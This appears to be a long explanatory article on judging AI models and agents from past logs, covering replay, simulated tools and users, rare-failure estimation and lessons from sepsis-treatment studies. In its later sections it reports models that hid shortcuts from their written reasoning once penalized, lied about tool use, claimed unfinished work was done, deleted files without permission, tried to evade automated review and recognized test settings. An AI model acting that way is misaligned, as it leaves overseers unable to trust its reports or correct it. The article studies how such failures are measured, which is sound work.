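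In the trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Under random assignment, voice no longer had the higher rate of emotional content, and text conversations had the most. Phang and colleagues concluded that people looking for emotional engagement tend to choose voice. This is good evidence of self-selection, but the trial may have missed an effect on people who seek emotional conversations, since about 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode.

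In the trial's best-known result, people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and socialized less. But participants chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum, so this part of the trial is as observational as a usage log. People who socialized less at the start later used the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09 between socializing and use). Heavier use was also associated with a larger drop in socializing (−0.22). Fang's group adjusted for participants' initial scores, but a breakup in the second week could still increase both loneliness and time spent chatting.

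The comparison between voice and text has a less obvious problem, which comes from adjusting for time spent. After that adjustment, the team found that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. However, the assigned mode itself affected how much time people spent, with averages of 4.4 minutes a day for text and 6.2 for the engaging voice. A text user who spends six minutes a day is therefore unusually keen compared with a typical user of the engaging voice. Comparing people who spent equal time means comparing different kinds of people, which loses some of the protection of random assignment. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, which weakens that protection further if people dropped out for different reasons in different groups.

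Participants' average loneliness fell over the month, but every group in the trial had a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the drop. In an earlier experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell in the control group too.

Another month-long experiment randomized how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that the relationship-seeking version improved people's mood in the moment by 2.5 percentage points, but the effect faded with repeated sessions. After a month, it made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. A developer who judged the two versions by how people felt right after a chat would have rated the relationship-seeking one higher.

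Average effects like these could hide harm to a small minority. In the usage data, most heavy voice users rarely showed any given emotional sign, but a few showed it in more than half of their conversations. The OpenAI and MIT trial included few such people, and its heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day. The people most at risk are therefore easier to find in the usage data, but those data can't show whether the chatbot made them lonelier.

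## Can logs judge an AI agent that acts over many steps?

An AI agent works through a task by calling tools, such as a code editor or a company database, and reading each result before choosing its next action. Judging an agent from logs is more like judging a treatment policy than grading a single chat reply. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next, and the outcome that matters, such as whether the finished program works, may appear only at the end.

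### Where the log runs out

Suppose an online shop charges some customers a cent too much, and its owner asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The old model fixed it in six steps, and the new model takes the same first two steps before trying something else.

| Step | Old model, from the log | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests; one fails | Same |
| 2 | Opens the file that calculates prices | Same |
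| 3 | Rewrites the rounding function | Upgrades the library that handles currencies |
| 4 | Runs the tests; two fail | Runs the tests; result unknown |
| 5 | Corrects the function | Unknown |
| 6 | Runs the tests; all pass | Unknown |

The log contains test results for the rewritten function but none for the upgrade, so it doesn't show whether the upgrade would fix the bug or break the whole checkout page. If the developer pasted the old results into the new run, the new model would receive test failures from code it never wrote. Replaying one response at a time doesn't solve this problem, because at step 5 the new model would be repairing the old model's function.

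Most runs are much longer than six steps. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If two models chose the same action 99% of the time, only 13% of runs with 200 calls would match from start to finish. Importance weights don't help here, for the same reason they failed on long stays in intensive care.

Testing a coding agent is easier than testing a treatment policy on patients, because the developer can often copy the code as it was and run the new model's commands on the copy. If the task involves nothing else, the developer needs the log only for the user's request and the starting point. But some agents also use systems outside the copy, such as a live database or a payment service. The developer may be unable to restore those to their earlier state, and giving an untested model access to the live versions could cause the damage the developer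 wants to predict.

### Another model plays the tools

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by having a language model write the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees, all with a full copy of the code available. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 then redid the final turn, which can include many tool calls, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools' responses. The team gave this simulator four aids, each with limits.

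| Aid | How it helps | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | An identical tool call can get the identical response, including a connection failure | The new model takes a different path |
| The code as it was at the time | The simulator can run a command and return the real output | The command needs a network or another outside system |
| A searchable database of past tool calls | It shows what a tool's responses usually look like | The right response depends on details of this task |
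| Read-only access to network services | It shows what a service returns | The agent has tried to change something in the service |

To measure realism, the team asked a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, to tell the real ending of a conversation from a simulated one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Every aid the team tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up.

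This is a large improvement, but the judge and the simulator are the same model and may have the same blind spots. The team also adjusted the simulator's instructions over eight rounds to fool this judge, though it strengthened the judge during those rounds. A different judge, or an engineer who knows the systems involved, might find more mistakes.

### Why a realistic run can have the wrong ending

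Suppose the library upgrade in the shop example breaks 3 of 412 tests, but the simulator reports that all 412 passed. That report looks plausible because real test runs often end that way. If such upgrades fail half the time and the simulator always reports success, the estimated success rate is twice the true one, but a judge who sees one pair of endings at a time has little evidence for telling the simulated ending from the real one.

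Running the tests in the copied code prevents this mistake, but similar ones can still happen when an agent uses outside systems. For example, an agent might delete duplicate customer records and then list the remaining records. A read-only database would still contain the duplicates, so the simulator has to record the deletion and work out its effects, including whether the command would also have deleted records the shop needed.

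How much this matters depends on what is being measured. OpenAI mainly wants to know how often a model tries to do something harmful, and an attempt to delete a user's files is visible in the command itself, whatever response the simulator writes. Williams and colleagues report a check that is more relevant to that purpose than the judge. When GPT-5.4 redid turns from its own coding sessions, its rates of misaligned behavior were similar to those in real use. But a simulator that passes this check could still give a poor estimate of how often an agent completes its tasks.

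Even a count of harmful attempts depends partly on the simulator, because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. If the simulated tools fail less often than real ones, the agent will look safer than it is.

### Training a world model on the logs

Another approach is to train a world model, which learns from logs how an environment responds to each action. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents one called ADWM for scoring agents without running them in the real environment.

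ADWM represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of 64 numbers. After the agent acts, ADWM predicts the next observation by starting from random numbers and gradually removing the noise, a technique called diffusion that is best known from image generators. Another component translates the prediction into a form the agent can read, the agent chooses its next action, and this repeats for up to 30 steps. The estimate is the average score of 32 or more simulated runs.

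The researchers tested ADWM on four text-based benchmarks: answering questions with a search tool, science experiments, household chores and online shopping. They took trained agents that had produced none of the logs and made weaker versions of each by replacing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of its actions with random ones. They then checked whether ADWM ranked the versions correctly. Its average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 means a perfect ranking. The best traditional estimator, weighted importance sampling, averaged 0.48.

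The order was easy to guess, which makes this result less impressive. According to the published scores, a rule that always ranks the less random version higher would have averaged about 0.95 on the five tests that used a single trained agent, while ADWM averaged 0.82. A rival method, fitted Q evaluation, at first scored about 0.9 on every test simply because its estimates automatically fell as randomness rose. Liu and colleagues noticed this and modified the method. Developers usually have to choose between two competent agents, but only one of the six tests included more than one trained agent, and most of the differences in that test came from added randomness.

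ADWM's estimates were also far from the real scores.

| Benchmark | Real score, trained agent | Real score, random actions | Estimate, trained agent | Estimate, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.165 | 0.065 | 0.508 | 0.364 |
| Science | 0.141 | 0.016 | 0.589 | 0.478 |
| Household chores, later agent | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.792 | 0.778 |
| Shopping | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.484 | 0.458 |

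On the household chores, random actions failed in all 72 real attempts, but the estimate for them was 0.778. This may be because the estimates are not success rates. The main text describes adding up predicted rewards, but the procedure in the appendix appears to record the closest an imagined run came to resembling a stored success. If so, a run that briefly looked promising would get as much credit as one that finished the job. Liu and colleagues say they tested only the ranking, so a developer can't judge from their estimates whether an agent is good enough to use.

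The ranking was unstable too. In five repetitions of that household test, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00 and was negative twice. The published figure of 0.80 comes from averaging the estimates before ranking them. The researchers also found that a world model's prediction errors on held-out data didn't reliably predict how accurate its evaluations would be, so developers can't rely on those errors to choose a model.

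### The optimistic patient model again

In the sepsis studies, models of the patient gave learned policies implausibly high scores, partly because the records contained few examples of some treatments. ADWM has the same weakness. For one of the household tests, it learned from 256 runs, of which only about nine (3.5%) succeeded. The team used each successful run five times in training, but this added no new information about how tasks succeed.

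The other reason was that the learner chose whichever treatments the model overrated. That didn't happen here, because the agents came from earlier projects and could not exploit ADWM's mistakes. A developer who trained an agent inside the world model, or used it to pick the best of several hundred candidates, would lose this protection.

ADWM also adds a source of optimism that the patient models didn't have. In reality, the response to an action depends on what has happened so far and on the action, whoever takes it. ADWM's formula has an additional factor:

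q(o′ | h, a) ∝ p(o′ | h) × p(a | o′, h) × C(o′)

Here h is the history, a is the action and o′ is a possible next observation. The first two factors together give the response inferred from the logs. C(o′) depends on the agent being tested and is larger when that agent would probably continue in the same way as the logged agents. If only one action remains and the formula is applied at its standard strength, C(o′) is the probability that the tested agent and a logged agent would independently choose the same action.

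To see the effect, suppose the tests pass after half of all edits. After a pass, both agents stop, so C is 1. After a failure, they would choose the same repair only 20% of the time, so C is 0.2. The simulated tests then pass with probability

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83%

The simulated environment is kinder than the real one because the two agents agree more often after a success.

Liu and colleagues state that, with a perfect model of the logs, their method would reproduce the tested agent's real runs exactly. The proof contains a mistake. Their formula should divide by the probabilities of the logged agent's choices, as importance weights do, but it doesn't. The claim holds only in special cases, such as when the logged agent picked at random from a fixed set of actions.

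The software uses a weaker approximation of C, so the real distortion may be smaller than in the example. The factor also seems to help with ranking, since the correlation on the shopping benchmark fell from 0.90 to 0.30 without it. A method can rank agents better while overestimating how successful they all are.

### Judging a health coach one turn at a time

Developers can avoid simulation by evaluating only a few of the agent's choices. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied an AI health coach that seven students used over 23 sessions. The students rated 280 of its 350 responses. The researchers kept the language model fixed and compared policies for two choices: which tool to use, if any, and whether to reply briefly or in detail. Each turn then has eight possible actions instead of a practically unlimited number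 of texts, so importance weights become usable again.

Each weight covers a single turn, so the result estimates how well the policy would do on that turn, given the conversation up to then. Ozolcer and Bae say they don't claim an unbiased estimate of a policy's value over a whole conversation. This matters because the choice of tools can affect later turns. Responses that took more than 30 seconds averaged 3.98 stars, compared with 4.25 for those that took less than 10. A coach that always used tools might make users wait repeatedly, and by the tenth turn they could be more impatient than anyone in the logs.

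Always using a tool got the highest total score, 0.304, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one got 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198, so the intervals overlap. Always using tools scored slightly lower on both of the unweighted measures, one for user satisfaction and one for tool results and engagement, so its lead depends on how the researchers weighted these measures for different users.

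For users who knew little about health but were confident in their own abilities, always using tools looked much worse than never using them. The researchers rightly warn that a good average can hide harm to a subgroup. But they divided only seven people into four groups, so this result may reflect one person's tastes. Hundreds of ratings from seven people also contain much less information than if each came from a different person, and the study doesn't report an effective sample size.

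The researchers also had to estimate how likely the coach was to choose each tool, although a developer can record these probabilities when the coach makes each choice.

Ozolcer and Bae also built a simulator with four invented types of user. Rewarding the coach for learning about the user in the first two turns raised its success rate from 93.5% to 97.0%. But simulated users respond as their designers programmed them to, so this result shows only that the reward helps if real users behave like the simulated ones.

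### Are simulated users too easy to please?

A language model can also simulate the user, which lets a developer test whole conversations. But once the agent does something new, the log doesn't contain the user's reaction, so the developer again depends on an invented one.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The same agent served all of them and succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

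Describing these differences to one simulator made some of its behavior more humanlike, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were also playing assigned roles, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply to coding.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks but too bad on hard ones, so a developer can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed number of points. Changing only the simulator shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a simulated test could miss problems that mainly affect those users.

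*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated customers with real ones who had their own money at stake. The data were 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, a simulator wrote the customer's next message, and another model rated how close the real and simulated customers were to buying, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding). For people who eventually bought, the simulated messages were rated 0.09 points higher than the real ones on average. For those who didn't, they were rated 0.40 points higher, and 13.5% of them showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of the real messages.

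This resembles a patient model that is accurate for survivors and too optimistic about patients who die. However, some gap between the two groups would appear even with a perfect simulator. Suppose half of customers ask about the price and later buy, the other half say "not now" and leave, and nothing earlier in the conversation shows which a customer will do. A perfect simulator would produce each reply half the time. Its simulated customers would therefore seem too keen compared with the real customers who left, and too reluctant compared with those who bought.

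The stronger evidence in Chen's study is that simulated customers were too keen on average. After a sales pitch, for example, 75% of them seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real customers. A developer who tested sales tactics on them would overestimate how well pressure works. When Chen told the simulator that it could lose interest, the average bias fell to about a fifth, but the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed. Chen concludes that better instructions don't solve the problem. But even a perfect simulator would show a gap, so the instructions may have worked better than Chen concludes.

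The study closest to an agent's work is *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), which uses 351 real sessions in which people and agents built things like web apps and games. In one session, the user had asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. When the researchers reran it with a simulated user, one agent delivered the image files and another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". In another, the real user had complained that a program's display wasn't updating, while the simulated user told the agent which function calls to correct, which makes an agent look more capable than it is.

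The team also tested methods for evaluating simulated users. They planted ten kinds of fault, such as ignoring the user's requirements or favoring one agent, and found that methods from three earlier studies caught only five or six. Simulated users told to approve broken work even got better combined scores. The team's own measures caught all ten faults, but the team had also designed the faults. When only half of the simulated users were told to approve broken work, the new measures of group behavior did no better than chance at detecting it.

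Finally, the researchers compared six simulators' rankings of nine agents with a reference ranking based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. The best simulator had a rank agreement (Kendall's τ) of 0.67, so it put about 6 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order. The simulator whose group behavior was most like that of real users had an agreement of only 0.44, or about 10 pairs in the wrong order. The reference ranking is also flawed, because it counts the end of a session as a sign of satisfaction, and some people stop because they have given up.

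## Which AI failures will past logs miss?

Replay and simulation both start from past conversations, and a new model can fail in ways those conversations don't reveal. A failure may be too rare to appear in the sample, or it may require a situation that never came up. It can also occur in a replayed response and go unlabeled because the grader doesn't recognize it. Collecting more of the same logs helps only with rare failures.

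### How much do zero failures rule out?

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its responses, and a developer replays n independent conversations. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

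p ≈ 3/n

Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can say only that the death rate is probably below 1%.

If a developer replays 100,000 conversations and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 1% chance of appearing in that sample, and about a 10% chance in a sample of a million. The developer would need to replay 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Yet a service with a billion conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly argues that if more than a billion people run agents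 continuously, even one-in-a-billion failures will add up.

The limit is weaker for small groups of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety analysis, notes that the rule also applies within subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If 1% of the 100,000 conversations come from teenagers, seeing zero failures among them is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 in 1,000.

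Finding unknown kinds of misbehavior takes even more data, because a single odd response is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehavior above a certain rate in real use. They assumed that their audit would reveal any new kind with at least 10 cases in the sample, and they allowed for up to 10 new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate they could rule out was 2.86 per 100,000, which is close to what the simple rule gives for a sample one-seventh the size. Their assumption about the audit is also strong, because the only evidence for it is one trick that the audit found in retrospect.

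Developers sometimes report zeros without any such limit. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". One of their examples is the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports that the model tried to get around an automated review in 0.0% of samples.

### Searching where failures are likely

A developer can find rare failures with fewer replays by choosing riskier conversations and then correcting for that choice. Williams and colleagues suggest this as a future improvement to deployment simulation.

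Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 asks an agent to move money between accounts, and that the agent sends money to the wrong place in one in 1,000 of those. The overall rate is one in 10 million. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 10 money transfers and almost certainly no failures. If the developer instead spends 50,000 replays on money transfers and 50,000 on everything else, about 50 of the transfers will fail. Multiplying that failure rate by the share of such conversations gives the right answer, one in 10 million, with a relative standard error of about 14%. (Finding 50,000 different transfers would take a log of about 500 million conversations, but sorting conversations is cheaper than replaying and grading them.)

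The other 50,000 replays now have to represent nearly all real use. A single failure among them would add 2 in 100,000 to the estimate, making it about 200 times as high. The sepsis scores had the same variance problem, since one heavily weighted survivor could determine the result. Even if none of those replays fails, by the rule of three, their failure rate could still be as high as 6 in 100,000. The developer now has a precise estimate of the risk from money transfers, but a less precise estimate than before of the risk from everything else.

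A failure can also be rare because the model seldom responds badly to a common request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Replay normally generates one response per conversation, which is enough to estimate an overall rate but can make a risky request look safe. This matters if users can repeat a request until the model complies.

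To estimate these small probabilities, Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They create it by comparing the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples and adding the difference while it writes, which makes harmful responses more common. They then give each harmful response an importance weight, the ratio of its probability under the real model to its probability under the unsafe version. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

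Importance weights fail when a developer reuses an old model's long responses, but here the researchers can design the sampling to keep the weights from becoming extreme. For example, they can have the unsafe version write only the first few tokens and the real model write the rest, so the ratio for every later token is exactly 1.

The unsafe version still has to fail in the same ways as the real model. Suppose the real model has two kinds of failure, each occurring once in 20,000 responses, for a total rate of one in 10,000. The unsafe version produces the first kind in half its responses and the second in only one in 10,000. In 500 samples, the second kind has a 95% chance of never appearing. The estimate is then about half the true rate, with a small standard error that makes it look precise. If the second kind does appear once, that one response adds 10 times the true rate to the estimate.

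Reichherzer and colleagues found large errors of this sort when models wrote whole functions, which can go wrong in several ways. They propose measuring the failure rate in a model that fails often and extrapolating the trend back to the model being evaluated. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate they measured directly. The extrapolation assumes the trend stays roughly constant, and they tested it only down to rates of about one in 100,000. Checking an estimate of one in 10 million would take the enormous sample the method is meant to avoid.

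In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the real model, without using an unsafe version, and shift sampling toward partly written responses that seem to be heading for the failure. All these methods require someone to specify the failure first, so they can measure a known danger but are unlikely to reveal a new one.

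### Situations that nobody has logged

The 3/n limit applies only to conversations like those in the sample. Suppose a new model can send emails, which the old one couldn't. After release, 2% of conversations use the feature, and the model emails the wrong person in one of every 200 of these. That is 10 misdirected emails per 100,000 conversations, but a developer who replays only old conversations would forecast zero, no matter how many they replay.

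Replaying old logs to test a new model has the same problem as using hospital records to evaluate a policy of giving no drugs when every severely ill patient received them. The hospital records lack information about an action that doctors never took. Replay allows the new model to take any action, but only in situations that arose with the old one.

A more capable model can face situations that are missing from past logs, even without new tools. People seldom bring a week-long programming project to a model that can't finish one, and those who try soon give up, so the logs contain few of the later stages where a better model might do damage. World events and new kinds of customers also change the conversations. Small changes in wording can matter too. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

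OpenAI's experiments with WildChat give some idea of how much outdated conversations affect a forecast. The dataset contains about a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024 from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

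That is a modest loss for conversations two to three years out of date. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) also found that GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in WildChat replays as in real use, although this misbehavior was new. So new misbehavior can appear in old situations. But across the five models studied, the range covering 95% of the forecasts included errors as large as a factor of 11. Such forecasts can separate common problems from rare ones, but they can't reliably show whether a problem has doubled.

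Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories for six kinds of misbehavior they considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. This can't be the typical error, because they also give an average factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misaligned behavior, including these six. The figure of 37 probably reflects a few very large errors that count for less under another way of averaging.

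Situations missing from the old chats are a plausible cause. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. But tools are also hard to reproduce in replay, which would affect the same categories. WildChat also differs from recent ChatGPT conversations in its users as well as its age. The study compared its forecasts with behavior in ChatGPT, where long agent tasks are much less common than in Codex, so its results don't show how badly old chats would predict a coding agent's behavior.

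### Failures that the grader doesn't recognize

If a grader catches only one in five cases of some failure and flags nothing in 100,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 15 in 100,000, because the developer has in effect checked only 20,000. If the grader never recognizes the failure, the absence of flags puts no upper limit on the rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for a drug's side effects before interpreting a report that there were none.

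Graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to recognize deception. If a model answers confidently that a bridge opened in 1931, nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the date was a guess. A grader who finds "I'm not sure, maybe 1931" in the reasoning can label the answer as concealed uncertainty.

Outside researchers usually can't see this reasoning, so Williams and colleagues tested what happens when the grader can't see it either. On WildChat, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. With more models, Sheahan and Carroll found an increase from 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error about tripled.

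The small average effect is good news for outside researchers, but it doesn't show that graders work well without the model's reasoning. OpenAI's measurements of real use, which served as the correct answers, came from graders that could read the model's reasoning. If a model deceives users without revealing it in its reasoning, both sets of graders will miss it.

Training can make a model hide its shortcuts from its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26%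 more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If we treat the 26% as an increase in the number of shortcuts, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from 888 to about 801. A grader that relied on the reasoning would have reported a 10% drop in shortcuts while the actual number rose.

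This was a small run and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was not penalized, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause of the change. Dragan and Popa cite the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

Hospital records have many gaps, but a patient's blood pressure doesn't depend on how researchers will later analyze it. Training, however, can change a model's behavior in response to how developers measure it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training with an imperfect monitor can favor undetected violations when breaking a rule earns more reward on average, even after penalties.

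Keeping the grader out of training reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. A developer who tests many candidates and releases the one with the fewest flags will tend to choose a model whose faults the grader misses. The AI Clinician team took a similar risk when it picked the policy with the highest estimated score out of 500.

### Can stress tests fill the gaps?

Williams and colleagues don't expect ordinary conversations to reveal extreme failures, and they call developers' stress tests crucial for rare, severe risks. In such a test, a tester can give a model a new email tool and a tempting opportunity to misuse it, without waiting for a user to create that situation.

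Stress testing is a good answer to the complaint that replay can't do everything. It works less well for failures that graders miss, because a stress test needs a grader too. Models also recognize many standard tests, so good behavior in one may not carry over to real use. And testers can only build situations they think of.

Stress-test scores may also depend more on ordinary failures than the tests' designers intend. Sheahan and Carroll compared their WildChat results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to look for dangerous behavior such as deception and resistance to oversight. The two rankings of 11 models agreed on 53 of 55 pairs, even though most WildChat conversations are short and harmless.

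One explanation for the match is that a model's behavior in everyday chats indicates how it behaves when the stakes are high. Another is that common faults, such as making things up or giving in too easily, account for much of the overall Petri score. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, which would produce some agreement on its own. If common faults explain the match, a good overall score on a stress test is weak evidence about extreme failures, and developers need to look at the results for each dangerous behavior separately.

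Even a well-designed stress test doesn't show how often a failure will happen in real use. If a model misuses the email tool in 5% of tempting situations, the developer still needs to know how common those situations will be. Logs can help the developer estimate this for an existing feature, but for a new one the developer has to guess until people start using it.

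## What should support a claim made from logs before anyone relies on it?

In 2019, critics and developers of the AI Clinician together wrote guidelines whose questions apply to AI models with little change. Even good answers to those questions only justify moving on to a stronger test.

### Questions from the 2019 guidelines

Gottesman and colleagues asked three questions in *Nature Medicine*:

- "Is the AI given access to all variables that influence decision making?" A doctor who sets a vasopressor dose needs to know about the patient's heart disease and the past 24 hours, and so does anyone evaluating a different dose.
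- "How big was that big data, really?" Because the effective sample size shrinks as a policy departs from practice, the group expected records to be more reliable for refining existing treatments than for discovering new ones.
- "Will the AI behave prospectively as intended?" Even with complete records and a perfect evaluation, a badly chosen reward or a data-processing error can produce a harmful policy. A good policy can also stop working in the same hospital a year later if standards of treatment change.

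The longer 2018 critique by Gottesman and colleagues adds two useful checks. They advised researchers to evaluate only decisions that doctors had made often enough, and they scored obviously bad policies with the same method as the learned policy.

| Check | Treatment policy | Claim about an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the data | Which doctors made the recorded decisions, and which patients are missing? | Which model and tools produced the logs, and which users are missing? |
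| Amount of data | How many patients carry most of the weight? | How many users, replays and actual failures is the estimate based on? |
| Support | Where did doctors rarely do what the policy recommends? | Which of the new model's tools and tasks are absent from the logs? |
| Confounding | What did doctors know that the records omit? | Why did users or the router pick that model, and who left a rating? |
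| Bad policies | Does random treatment or no treatment score well? | Does a model that refuses everything, or has a planted fault, score well? |
| Future use | Will the policy work in another hospital, or next year? | Will users, tools and instructions be the same after release? |

Suppose a developer replays 50,000 conversations and reports that a new agent deleted files without permission 6 times, compared with 12 for the old one. If the two agents were equally risky, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 24% of the time. An agent that refused every task would delete no files, so the developer should also report how much work each agent completed. If the agent had no access to files in most of the conversations, those conversations provide almost no evidence about deletion.

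An evaluation method that fails the bad-policy check by ranking a useless model first can't support a claim about a good one. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because a method that ranks the useless model last may still be unable to distinguish between two competent models.

### Testing the AI Clinician against known hazards

Researchers can also check what a policy recommends without estimating what would happen to the patients. Festor, Jia and colleagues, including Komorowski and Faisal, did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They used expert opinion and published research to define four dangerous decisions, then counted how often doctors made them and how often the program recommended them at 984,269 decision points in MIMIC-III.

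| Patient's condition | Dangerous decision | Decision points with this condition | Doctors made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Mean blood pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 liters of accumulated fluid, and high pressure in the central veins | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

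The program recommended significantly fewer dangerous decisions than doctors made in every scenario except the third, where the difference could be chance. Over all four, the published totals are 21,489 for doctors and 20,079 for the program, about 6% fewer. (The doctors' four counts actually add up to 22,489. Overlap between scenarios could explain the difference, but a gap of exactly 1,000 looks like a slip in addition.)

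The team then kept the reward for survival but added a penalty of 30 points for each dangerous decision in the training data, an amount they chose by trial and error. The retrained policy made 18,929 dangerous recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors' published total, and recommended low doses of vasopressor more often.

The comparison with doctors probably makes the program look better than it is. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients who were less sick, which may have been sensible. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data, and that doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately, for example after certain brain hemorrhages. The count for the retrained policy is more useful without that comparison. After training designed to prevent these decisions, the program still recommended them in 1.9% of cases, so anyone using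 it would want a separate filter to block them.

The study's estimates of value are much less believable. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and −100 for death, a value of 0 would mean that half the patients died, but mortality in the 2018 study's MIMIC-III data was 22.5%. A value of 99.5 would mean at most one death in 400 patients. The interquartile range for the original policy's score is 99.5 to 99.5, which suggests that a few patients had nearly all the weight. The hazard counts don't depend on those weights, so they are still informative even if the values are wrong.

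### Recording and randomizing choices

A developer can store the probability of each choice when the system makes it, such as a router's choice of model or an agent's choice of tool. This adds almost no overhead, and nobody then has to estimate the behavior policy, a step that caused large errors with hospital records. But if some requests always go to the same model, the stored probabilities can't make up for the lack of data on how other models would have handled them.

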